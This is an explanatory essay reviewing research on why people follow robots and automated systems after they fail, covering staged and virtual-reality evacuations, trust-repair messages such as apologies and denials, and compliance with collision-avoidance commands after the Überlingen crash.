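The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain with a forehead sensor and measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva. When the expressive robot made errors, activity increased in areas that people use to reason about other minds. Men with more oxytocin at that point trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. This was unexpected because oxytocin is better known for bonding between parents and children or between partners. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that the hormone can also make people more alert when someone breaks a social rule.

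George Mason University's article compares the men's experience to a social betrayal, which goes further than the evidence. People can use the same brain areas to work out what an illogical remark was supposed to mean, without suspecting any ill will. The link with oxytocin is a correlation in a group of about 25 men, and the analysis that connected brain activity, oxytocin, trust and influence in a chain was exploratory. In the main experiment, the errors also always came last, when the men had been in the laboratory longest. Additional analyses that varied the order found effects in the same direction, but Topoglu and colleagues describe the support from these analyses as small.

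The fall in influence is a behavioural measure from a conversation with a real robot in the room. But the robot's arguments were worse in the third interaction, so the men had good reason to ignore them even if they did not resent the robot. A fourth interaction with sensible arguments would have shown whether they still resisted good advice. The motionless robot lost influence too, so people can stop following a machine without taking its errors as a personal offence.

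## Why do people sometimes follow a machine that has just failed?

The men who talked with Pepper took less of its advice once it began to make errors. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and four colleagues, reports a different reaction to a guide robot in a staged fire. All 26 people in the main test followed the robot when the alarm went off, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

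A machine's failure can affect whether people follow it, even if many still do. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare how many people follow the machine after it fails with how many follow it when it has worked properly. Some of the best-known experiments lack this comparison.

### The staged fire

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a press release from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot." The robot led each participant to a meeting room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some participants, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. While participants were reading, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. According to the press release, the robot then pointed to an exit at the back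 of the building, and participants ignored the marked doorway they had come in by.

The figure of 26 leaves out four people. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 took part, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that two more stayed in the room. If the two who stayed count as not following, the rate is 26 out of 28, or 93 percent. But they may never have seen the robot pointing, because the robot was in the hallway.

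Everyone followed the robot, so the earlier failure made no visible difference. But each half had only about 13 people, and when 13 out of 13 people do something, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate still goes down to about 75 percent. The failure could have made up to a quarter of people unwilling to follow the robot without the experiment detecting it. It is unlikely to have had that effect on half of them, as a failure did in the emergency version of the online maze.

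Reports of the experiment often give a different figure. Research & Development World quotes Robinette's count, in which 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. That count includes 16 people from small follow-up tests of how badly the robot had to behave before people stopped following it. All 26 people in the main test followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the follow-up tests, or 69 percent, must have followed it too.

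Some of the 16 people had seen the robot stop moving and had heard an experimenter say it was broken. For others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit. Most of them did not leave the way they had come in, but some of these people just stood and waited, so most did not necessarily go into the dark room. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), people stopped following only when the robot made errors during the emergency itself. The overall rate of 88 percent therefore combines people who saw a competent robot with people who saw one that performed badly, and it does not measure how likely someone is to follow a faulty machine.

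People in the main test were not walking into danger either. The back exit was unfamiliar, but the smoke was in the hallway they had come in through, so someone who knew nothing about the robot might also have preferred the back exit.

A later experiment suggests that people readily follow guide robots in real buildings. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes how researchers set off a smoke alarm around 112 people who were not expecting it, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The paper reports that 95.28 percent followed, which is 101 out of 106, so the percentage probably leaves out six people. When nearly everybody follows a robot anyway, a moderate loss of trust may not change what they do.

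### Fire and gunfire in virtual reality

Fake emergencies are hard to run because researchers have to frighten people without putting them at risk, and at a university word soon spreads that the emergency is fake. For reasons like these, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) moved the work into virtual reality in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A team led by the University of California, Merced published the main result in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026.

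*화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), a Korean news article, describes an experiment in which about 300 students put on headsets and saw a virtual copy of the laboratory they were sitting in. A robot then showed them around a virtual building. It lost its way twice and admitted the mistake each time. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, students heard screams and breaking glass. The robot told them that there was an emergency and that they should follow it.

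Fifty-nine percent of the students followed the robot's directions, walking past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire. The rate was 69 percent for a humanoid robot and 49 percent for a plainer one. When the robot shut down instead of giving directions, every student fled to safety or hid.

This is stronger evidence of a machine's influence than the staged fire because it included a shutdown condition. None of the students headed for danger without the robot's directions, while 59 percent did with them, so the directions account for the whole difference.

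But the result does not show that the students ignored the robot's mistakes. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a shooting scenario in which every participant sees the robot get lost twice. Without a comparison group whose robot never got lost, we cannot tell how many of the 41 percent who refused did so because of the mistakes. If 90 percent would have followed a faultless robot towards the gunman, then the mistakes stopped many students from following.

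### Trust in the people running the experiment

People in a simulated fire may follow a robot that has just failed because they assume that a university would not let it lead them into a real one. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the researchers who ran the 2016 experiment considered that people may not have felt in real danger, or may have followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment. A reader commenting on *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, suggested that the robot may have stood in for the experimenter who had told people to follow it.

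The results of the shutdown condition partly counter this objection. All of the students hid or fled once the robot stopped giving directions, so they understood what was dangerous and what was safe, and acted on it. If they had thought the whole thing was a game, they could have wandered around or waited for it to end.

Holbrook and colleagues also tried to keep students from feeling obliged to follow the robot. In an earlier, peaceful building, the robot told each student that they could go anywhere, followed them around for two minutes, and asked them to lead the way out by any exit they liked. It also told them its software was separate from the program that chose the buildings and events, which gave them reason to think the robot didn't know what was coming.

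This evidence does not completely rule out trust in the experimenters as an explanation. A student who thought "they wouldn't let their robot hurt me" would hide when the robot was off and follow it when it was on, which is the pattern the study found. The students also knew that virtual bullets could not hit them.

There is also some evidence that headsets don't make people reckless. In *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, researchers registered their plan in advance, then repeated an evacuation experiment from a real building in a matching virtual one. In both versions, people followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although there were familiar ones nearby. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were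 all close to those in the real building.

The validation in a real building is good evidence that a headset does not by itself make people follow robots. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that people follow because they trust the experimenters, since the participants in the building were also in a university study and could have trusted its organisers just as much. The validation also involved a longer walk to an exit, and nobody can check in a real building whether people would follow a robot towards a gunman.

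### A failure that seems irrelevant

Another reader of Schneier's blog argued that the robot's mistakes in guiding people to a meeting room gave them little reason to distrust it in the staged fire. The robot was an emergency guide, and finding meeting rooms was not its main job. A machine can be bad at that task and still have the fire exits stored correctly.

The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. In the follow-up tests, errors during the emergency discouraged people from following the robot, although errors on the way to the meeting room had not. Far more people gave up on the robot in the online maze, where it had failed at the same task it was about to repeat. In the drone game described earlier, people also adjusted their view of a machine's capability when the next task needed a different skill.

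The explanation works less well for the virtual building. There, the robot got lost and then offered to guide people through the same building, so it had already failed at the task it was offering to do. A student could still have thought the robot had a special emergency route, but its mistakes were much harder to dismiss.

Some people may not notice a failure. While preparing the maze, Robinette and colleagues tried out a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others watched a robot repeatedly hit a wall and did not realise anything was wrong. The researchers dropped both behaviours from the experiment. In the staged fire, a few people may also have mistaken the detour for a normal route. The students in virtual reality could hardly have missed the failure, because the robot told them it had made a mistake.

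### Having nothing better to go on

A person who doesn't know where to go may do best to follow even a robot that is often wrong, because under the choice rule the robot only has to be more likely to be right than they are. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, add that people might assume a robot has knowledge it doesn't have. For example, someone in a smoky hallway might think the robot is connected to the building's sensors.

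If people follow for lack of information, they should follow less when they have another source of it. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes an online experiment that varied this. A robot guided people through a virtual building to a meeting room, with or without mistakes. When an emergency began, it offered to lead them to an exit on the right. Some people also saw a crowd running to the left. The percentages who followed the robot were:

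| Robot's earlier guidance | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 75% | 45% |
| Mistakes | 60% | Under 12% |

The mistakes reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd and by at least 33 points when there was one. So people remembered the mistakes, but acted on them mostly when they had something else to follow. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them calmly, which makes a crowd a natural alternative to the robot.

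The online experiment is the clearest evidence for any of the explanations, because it varied both the mistakes and the alternative. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 virtual-reality shooting study, in which several characters flee through nearby exits while the robot, which has already got lost twice, heads the other way. Based on the online experiment, hardly anybody should have followed the robot. A few fleeing characters may be less persuasive than a crowd, or people wearing headsets in a simulated shooting may notice less than people looking at a screen at home.

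People can also disregard information they already have. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which people acted as operators of an armed drone and decided whether targets were enemy fighters or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their decision. According to a UC Merced press release, *Study* (2024), about two-thirds of people changed their minds when the robot disagreed, although the researchers had told them its abilities were limited and it could be wrong.

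Random advice gives no information about the target, so anyone who had seen anything of the target would have done better to ignore the advice. Suppose someone is right 70 percent of the time on their own, the robot disagrees with half of their decisions, and they give in two-thirds of the time when it does. They will reverse a third of their decisions, right or wrong, and be right only 57 percent of the time.

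The drone experiments show that a general warning does not stop people deferring to a machine when they are unsure of their own view. Someone in a fire who half remembers the way out is in a similar position. But the participants had not watched the robot fail, so the experiments don't show how they would have reacted to a failure.

### Stress

홍 reports that the virtual-reality study's researchers think extreme stress narrows what people see and consider, and makes them readier to rely on others. If so, people might walk past an exit because they never saw it. Wagner similarly argues that people in emergencies tend to be tense and confused, and may react to a robot without considering how well it has performed.

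Students in the shutdown condition faced the same smoke, heat and screams, and all of them found somewhere safe, so stress did not make them unable to spot an exit or a hiding place. Stress may still have made people more willing to obey when the robot told them to follow, but showing this would require comparing frightened people with calm ones given the same instruction.

Holbrook and colleagues planned to look for such an effect by tracking where people looked, how much their pupils widened and how hard they gripped the controllers. These measurements could show whether the most frightened students were the most likely to follow the robot. But that correlation wouldn't establish that fear made them follow, because following a robot towards gunfire is itself frightening.

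Stress may add to compliance, but people also follow poor instructions from machines when they are under little stress. In the 2023 evacuation, about 95 percent of people followed the robot when a smoke alarm sounded, though there were no flames. The drone operators had an unpleasant decision to make but were in no danger themselves.

### A companion or an authority

People may follow a robot because they think it is on their side. 홍 reports that in the virtual-reality study, students who liked robots more were more likely to follow one into danger. The researchers warn that the instinct to stick together becomes dangerous when people treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. On this reading, the students relied on the robot's benevolence after seeing its ability fail.

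The gap of 20 percentage points between the two robots is consistent with this. If each robot guided about 100 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 7 to 33 points, so the gap is probably real but could be fairly small. However, people may have followed the humanoid because it looked more advanced and they thought it more capable, rather than because they thought it kinder. To find out, researchers would have to show people both robots making the same mistakes, then compare how they rate each robot's ability and goodwill.

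In the drone experiments, human likeness mattered less. People trusted the most humanlike robot on the screen only modestly more than the least humanlike one, and a robot physically in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. Ayaz and colleagues report that errors reduced Pepper's influence whether or not the robot had an expressive manner. Since 49 percent of students followed even the plainer robot, a human shape can't be the main reason people follow machines into danger.

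People seem more likely to follow a robot that stays with them. In the online experiment with the crowd, some people had a robot that led them all the way to the exit, and others had stationary robots that pointed them from one to the next. Without a crowd or any earlier mistakes, 75 percent followed the robot that led them and 27 percent followed the stationary robots. That could be because a robot that stays close feels like a companion, but it is also easier to follow something moving ahead of you than to walk towards a robot you may not be able to see yet.

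GTRI instead suggests that the robot in the staged fire became an "authority figure" that people were more inclined to trust under time pressure. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority, because many people are slow to leave. In the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, rescuers found people still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. But people follow an authority just as readily when its instruction is wrong. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack, announcements in the same complex told people to go back to their desks.

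Two experiments outside emergencies support the idea that people will do odd things because a robot tells them to. In one, by Bainbridge and colleagues, people were likely to follow strange and potentially destructive instructions under certain conditions, according to Robinette and colleagues. In the other, by Salem and colleagues (2015), people carried out a robot's unusual requests even though they had seen it make errors, which makes this experiment the closest match to the staged fire. But both experiments took place in real rooms, where people could again have assumed that somebody responsible had approved the request.

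A sign and an official role are not enough to keep people following a robot after it fails. In the emergency version of the maze, the robot had a sign identifying it as an evacuation robot, but many of the people it had failed still rejected it. In the staged fire and the virtual building, every robot was a guide, so those experiments cannot show how many people would have followed a robot without that role, such as a cleaning robot in the corridor.

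### Why the online maze gave the opposite result

The maze and the staged fire came from the same group of researchers, and the robot failed in both. They differed in several other ways:

| | Online maze, emergency version | Staged fire, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A game in a web browser | A building with smoke and an alarm |
| The robot's failure | Did not get the person out in time | Took a poor route to a meeting room |
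| When people chose | Before entering the second maze | During the alarm |
| Alternative to the robot | Search an unfamiliar maze alone | Go back through smoke to a marked exit |
| Followed after a failure | About half of 60 | All of about 13 |

GTRI points to the first difference, contrasting the fire with earlier simulations that had no realistic emergency. Robinette and colleagues also suggest that people in the maze rejected the robot because they were concentrating on getting out quickly, unlike people who only had to deal with an odd request. That may explain why the maze results differ from Salem's, but not why they differ from the results in the fire, where people presumably wanted to get out quickly too.

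The online setting doesn't explain everything either. The crowd experiment was also online, but when there was no crowd, the robot's mistakes led to a drop of only 15 points, compared with 47 in the emergency maze. In the crowd experiment, as in the staged fire, the robot made its mistakes on the way to a meeting room and offered help after the emergency had begun. This suggests that what the robot failed at, or when people had to choose, matters more than whether the building is real.

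Some separate evidence suggests that when people choose affects whether they follow a robot. Before people entered the maze, they were asked directly whether they wanted the robot's help. Even though it had not yet done anything wrong, 30 percent of those in the emergency version turned it down, and many of them wrote that they would not trust a machine with their survival. In the staged fire, people were not asked. They opened a door, saw smoke, and found a robot already pointing somewhere. To refuse, they had to think of another way out while the alarm was sounding.

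People who went back to the failed robot in the emergency maze often gave reasons that would make little sense in a real fire. Thirteen said they were curious, eight thought the robot did better than they could alone, and six expected it to improve in the second round. The maze results may therefore overstate how many people would knowingly choose a failed robot in a real emergency. They may also understate how many would follow one that was already leading the way.

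## What restores compliance after a failure?

About half the people in the emergency maze gave up on the robot after it failed them once. Trust repair is anything a machine says or does to regain a person's trust after a failure, usually a short message. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes four kinds. An apology expresses regret and invites forgiveness. A denial puts the blame elsewhere, an explanation gives the reason for the failure, and a promise turns the person's attention to future performance.

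These messages don't improve the machine's performance, and on average they do little for trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, which compared repair with no repair. Repair had a significant effect, but Esterwood considers it too small to be useful in practice. Apologies and explanations worked best. However, an average can hide large differences between situations, and one experiment suggests that the same message can fail or succeed depending on when people see it.

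### Apologies and promises at the moment of choice

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports a simulated evacuation with 319 online participants. A robot led each person through a virtual office building to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. The screen then announced a fire alarm, and the person had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the people who had been led directly to the meeting room, 71 percent followed the robot, compared with 24 percent of those who had been led on a detour and received no message.

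In six other groups the robot also took the detour, and a speech bubble appeared above it at some point:

| Speech bubble | When it appeared | People | Did significantly more follow than without a bubble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | On arrival at the meeting room | 34 | No |
| "I promise to be a better guide next time." | On arrival at the meeting room | 25 | No |
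| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | During the emergency | 34 | Yes |
| "I promise to be a better guide this time." | During the emergency | 33 | Yes |
| "This exit is closer." | During the emergency | 41 | Yes |
| (empty) | During the emergency | 38 | No |

The late apology and the late promise raised compliance to about the level seen with the robot that had taken the direct route. Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait to address its mistake until the person next has to decide whether to trust it.

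The evidence that waiting helps is stronger for promises than for apologies. Significantly more people followed the robot after the late promise than after the early one, but the difference between the two apologies could be due to chance. The analysis also leaves out people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. Nearly all of them seem to have come from the groups with speech bubbles, since 56 and 58 people remained in the two groups without one, but only 25 in the early-promise group. The results therefore describe people who read and remembered the message, and in a real fire many people might not read or remember it.

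Everyone in the analysis remembered what the robot had told them, so forgetting can't explain why the early messages failed. The late bubbles may have drawn attention to the robot, but an empty bubble did not significantly increase compliance. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" has little effect because there may never be a next time, while a promise about "this time" concerns a choice the person is making now. The wording and timing of the promise changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The wording of the apology hardly changed, and its timing made no clear difference, which fits the idea that the words "this time" were part of the reason the late promise worked.

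Another possible reason is that people were asked in the meeting room, after any early message and before the alarm, whether the robot had guided them well. After a detour with no message, only 36 percent said yes. Someone who has just answered no in writing may not want to contradict that answer by following the robot. A late apology, unlike an early one, comes after the answer and gives the person a new reason to follow. The experiment did not test this explanation.

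An immediate apology may still improve people's ratings of a robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. In the fetching task, trust averaged 76.5 out of 100 after a success and 57.0 after a failure. It rose to 65.6 after the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, recovering 44 percent of the lost trust. In the counting task, 38 percent was recovered.

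Every student received the apology, so some of this recovery might have happened without it. The robot also recovered more in perceived warmth than in perceived competence. In the fetching task, warmth ratings went back up to the high 70s, but competence ratings rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. The students were probably right to rate the two differently, because being polite doesn't make a robot better at fetching.

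### When the machine keeps failing

A promise is risky because the machine may break it. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. It also cites one by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell further when a robot made a promise and then failed again than when it had not responded to its failure.

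Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises after repeated failures. According to a University of Michigan School of Information press release, *Robot* (2023), 240 people took part. Each worked in a virtual warehouse, checking the serial numbers of boxes that a robot picked out. The robot made three mistakes and followed each with its assigned kind of message. No message fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. All except denials restored belief in its benevolence, and denials consistently worked worst.

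The incomplete recovery may mean that people judged the robot correctly. A robot that gets three of the warehouse task's ten boxes wrong is right 70 percent of the time, so a message that restored full belief in its ability would have misled people. The experiment also measured these beliefs only once, at the end, so it cannot show whether the messages worked at first and then stopped working. Esterwood describes a related experiment that measured trust after each mistake and found that the messages made a significant difference only after the second mistake.

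Compensating people for the damage may work better than words. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let people down. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing both trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again.

### Denying the failure

Among people, whether an apology or a denial better restores trust can depend on the accusation. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) describes a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues about an accountant who had filed a client's taxes incorrectly. People trusted the accountant more after an apology if the accusation was ignorance of the tax code, but more after a denial if it was deliberate wrongdoing. One explanation is that people readily forgive a lapse in skill but treat a single dishonest act as revealing someone's character,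 so admitting to dishonesty damages trust.

Sebo and colleagues tested this with a robot called Echo and 82 people, who played a shooting game against it. Echo promised not to freeze the person's spaceship, then froze it. With some people it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it celebrated. After the round it either apologised or denied having pushed the button. In the next round, people could freeze Echo's ship in return, although this earned them about 58 points on average and the alternative earned about 90. The percentages who froze it were:

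| Echo's reaction to freezing the ship | Then apologised | Then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | 14% | 29% |
| Celebration | 30% | 60% |

Players retaliated more after a denial, whether the attack looked accidental or deliberate, which does not match the pattern Kim and colleagues found. Trust ratings at the end of the game came closer to that pattern. When the attack looked accidental, trust in Echo averaged 3.54 on a seven-point scale after an apology and 2.73 after a denial. When it looked deliberate, trust was slightly higher after a denial, but that difference could be due to chance.

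Every participant heard either an apology or a denial, so the experiment cannot show whether the apologies calmed people or the denials annoyed them. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. Retaliation is also different from refusing an instruction, since a driver who is angry with a navigation app can still take the next turn it suggests.

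Echo's denials were false, and a false denial can do more harm later. Kim and colleagues found that when people learned someone had lied in denying deliberate wrongdoing, they trusted that person even less than if the person had apologised.

### Explaining the failure

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that telling people why an automated aid might err increased both their trust in it and their use of it, even when this was unwarranted. In three studies, students decided whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err.

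Explaining why a machine failed ought to help people decide when to follow it. If someone knows that it mistakes shadows for soldiers, they can check its answer when there are shadows and accept it otherwise. But the explanation can also make every error look like an understandable exception, and people may then follow the machine more often without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

The benefit of an explanation can take time to appear. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a firefighting game in which 38 people worked with a robot that at one point refused to come when called. It told half of them only "I'm busy" and explained to the others that it had to help somebody leave the building first, which was true. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. The robot became available again after 30 seconds, and by the end of the game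 trust had risen to 7.89 with the explanation and 6.21 without it.

A longer questionnaire, which people completed before and after the game, showed a much smaller benefit. Trust fell by 5.8 points in the group that received the explanation and by 6.4 points in the group that did not. People also had to use the robot to put out some of the fires, so the study does not show whether the explanation would have persuaded anyone to use the robot again if they had been free to stop.

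How well an explanation repairs trust also depends on the cause it gives. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and an explanation that reflected on the robot's integrity repaired it least. Kox and colleagues similarly found that trust was harder to repair after a choice than after an error. Companies therefore have a reason to blame circumstances even when their machine was at fault.

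### Admitting the error

A machine can admit an error only if it detects it. Tabatabaei and colleagues tested how much this matters with 54 people, who each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Each time, it either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding one.

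Each person saw three responses, one after each failure. In one, the robot continued as though nothing had happened. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to fix any problems. In the third, it named the fault, apologised, and corrected the mistake if a piece was missing or misplaced.

People trusted the robot more when it admitted a misplaced piece or a failed grip than when it ignored the error. A vague admission helped about as much as a precise one. When the robot admitted that it had frozen, the admission made no detectable difference, perhaps because some people took the pause for processing time. Every admission included an apology, and some came with a correction, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of admission alone.

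An admission can still be useful apart from its effect on trust. When the robot put a piece in the wrong place, one participant wrote, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong." With an admission, this person would have known that the mistake was the robot's. Someone following a machine's directions has the same problem when the road ahead does not match the instruction.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied whether the robot repeated the same failure. It failed in the same way all three times for 18 people and in three different ways for 36. The researchers thought people might take varied failures as a sign that the whole machine was unsound, but see a repeated failure as confined to one part. Varied failures made the robot seem less intelligent after the second failure, but not after the third, and had no significant effect on trust. Average trust dropped from 6.66 to 5.69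 on a seven-point scale after the first failure and changed little after later ones.

Only six people saw each type of failure repeated, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on trust. It also did not measure compliance. A repeated fault might affect compliance more than trust, because people can learn to work around it. A driver who knows that an app mistakes farm tracks for roads can ignore it on farmland and follow it in town.

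### A run of correct instructions

Trust can recover without any apology or explanation. In Webb and colleagues' game, people whose robot only told them it was busy regained about half the trust they had lost. In Sebo and colleagues' game, 45 percent of those who saw Echo celebrate froze its ship at the first opportunity. The published averages imply that only about 19 percent did so at each of the next two opportunities.

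This can be slow. In the earlier worked example, it took 16 successes to make up for one failure, while an apology takes a few seconds. People in these games also had to keep playing with the robot. Elsewhere, a robot may not get the chance to do better, as Esterwood warns in the University of Michigan School of Information press release. It is then legitimate to use a message to persuade a person to give a good machine another try, preferably on a task where a second failure would do little harm.

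### Which messages are evidence?

A message tells a person something about the next instruction only if a reliable machine is more likely to send it than an unreliable one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds that the machine is reliable after the message = odds before × P(message | reliable) / P(message | unreliable)

If designers program both good and bad machines to apologize after every failure, the apology doesn't help a person tell which kind they are dealing with. It should therefore leave their trust where the failure left it.

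Such an apology can lead people to make worse decisions. Suppose the person whose trust fell from 0.80 to 0.57 after a failure has a 0.65 chance of being right on her own. She should now refuse the machine's instructions. If an apology restores 44 percent of the lost trust, as in Naderi and colleagues' fetching task, her trust rises to 0.67 and she complies again. If the machine is really right 57 percent of the time, the apology has reduced her chance of being right from 65 percent to 57 percent. She benefits if the machine is really right 80 percent of the time, but she can't tell from the apology how accurate it is.

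Admitting a mistake does not by itself make the next instruction safer. In an extreme case, the virtual-reality robot admitted getting lost and then directed students towards danger. In Robinette and colleagues' evacuation, the message "This exit is closer" seemed more informative because it was about the choice people had to make, but the two exits were about equally far away, and people accepted the claim without checking it. They came to no harm because the robot's exit was a real one, but they might have followed just as readily if it had been blocked.

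Other responses can help people judge whether the machine will fail again. A promise is informative if something has changed, for example if the company has corrected the map. A denial is informative if it is true and the cause, such as a flash flood, is unlikely to recur. Compensation can be a sign of quality because it costs a company more when its machine fails often, although a rich company may pay anyway.

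Admitting an error helps most before the person acts on it. Suppose a machine gives 100 instructions, 80 of them right, and detects and withdraws 15 of the 20 wrong ones in time. Of the remaining 85, 80 (94 percent) are right, so the person has good reason to follow them. An admission after the harm is done helps with later decisions only if it shows that the machine can detect its errors or helps the person predict the next one.

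An unreliable machine can apologize more easily than it can give correct instructions. A machine that is right 90 percent of the time is about 7.6 times as likely to give five correct instructions in a row as one that is right 60 percent of the time (0.9⁵ / 0.6⁵). This calculation assumes the five instructions were as difficult as the next one, so five easy successes are weaker evidence about a hard instruction.

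## What happens in cockpits, warehouses and clinics?

An airline pilot can't learn to trust a collision-avoidance system from a run of correct commands, because the system rarely issues commands. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports one command for every 6,567 flight hours in the busy airspace over western and central Europe. A pilot who flies 850 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. Participants in many laboratory experiments receive dozens of instructions in an hour and soon learn whether each was right. At work, people often have to depend on training and rules instead, and refusing an instruction can get them fired or lead to other people's deaths.

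### The Überlingen collision

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and first alerts the crew to them. If a collision seems likely, it commands the crew to climb, descend or level off, and aviation standards assume the crew will start to respond within five seconds. When both aircraft need to move, the two systems coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

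On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger too late. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last 50 seconds in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

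| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands a climb as the crew begin to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew obey |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
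| 21:35:19 | | Crew tell Zurich about their TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the climb command three seconds after it came, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Nothing in that exchange suggests that the crew distrusted the machine. They were already carrying out the first instruction when a conflicting one arrived. In the online evacuation described earlier, people were much less likely to follow a robot when a crowd ran the other way. A controller is probably harder to ignore than a crowd, since pilots follow controllers' instructions on every flight.

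The controller also had worse information than the machine. He told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left, and he repeated his instruction before either crew had told him about the TCAS commands.

The BFU also blamed the rules, which it found incomplete and partly contradictory. Both crews had received TCAS training, but only the Boeing's pilots had regularly practised whole flights together in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew may therefore have had little practice in resolving such a conflict within seconds.

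The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, now requires pilots to follow a TCAS command unless doing so would put them in greater danger, such as from high ground or a stall, according to OPSGROUP. American pilots already put TCAS commands ahead of the controller's instructions, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

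The rule is this strict because a TCAS command is only safe if the other crew also follow theirs. The choice rule discussed earlier doesn't account for this, since it only compares the machine's chance of being right with the person's own. The Boeing's crew obeyed and died because the Tupolev's crew did not. A pilot who uses their own judgement may therefore steer into the path of someone who is following instructions.

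### Do pilots follow the commands now?

Pilots still often respond too weakly or too slowly to commands from the collision-avoidance system TCAS. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data to examine 1,176 commands that each lasted at least eight seconds. By a strict standard, 38 percent of crews were climbing or descending at the required rate after eight seconds. Among commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55 percent of crews had reached the required rate after 12 seconds.

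The strict standard is a little unfair, because an aircraft that is descending when it gets a climb command may not be able to reach the required rate in eight seconds. A second method allowed for this and for the pilot's reaction time. By that method, 55 percent of crews were following the command after eight seconds, and another 31 percent were moving in the right direction but too weakly. Compliance was worse for the commands to climb or descend, at no more than 33 percent by either method.

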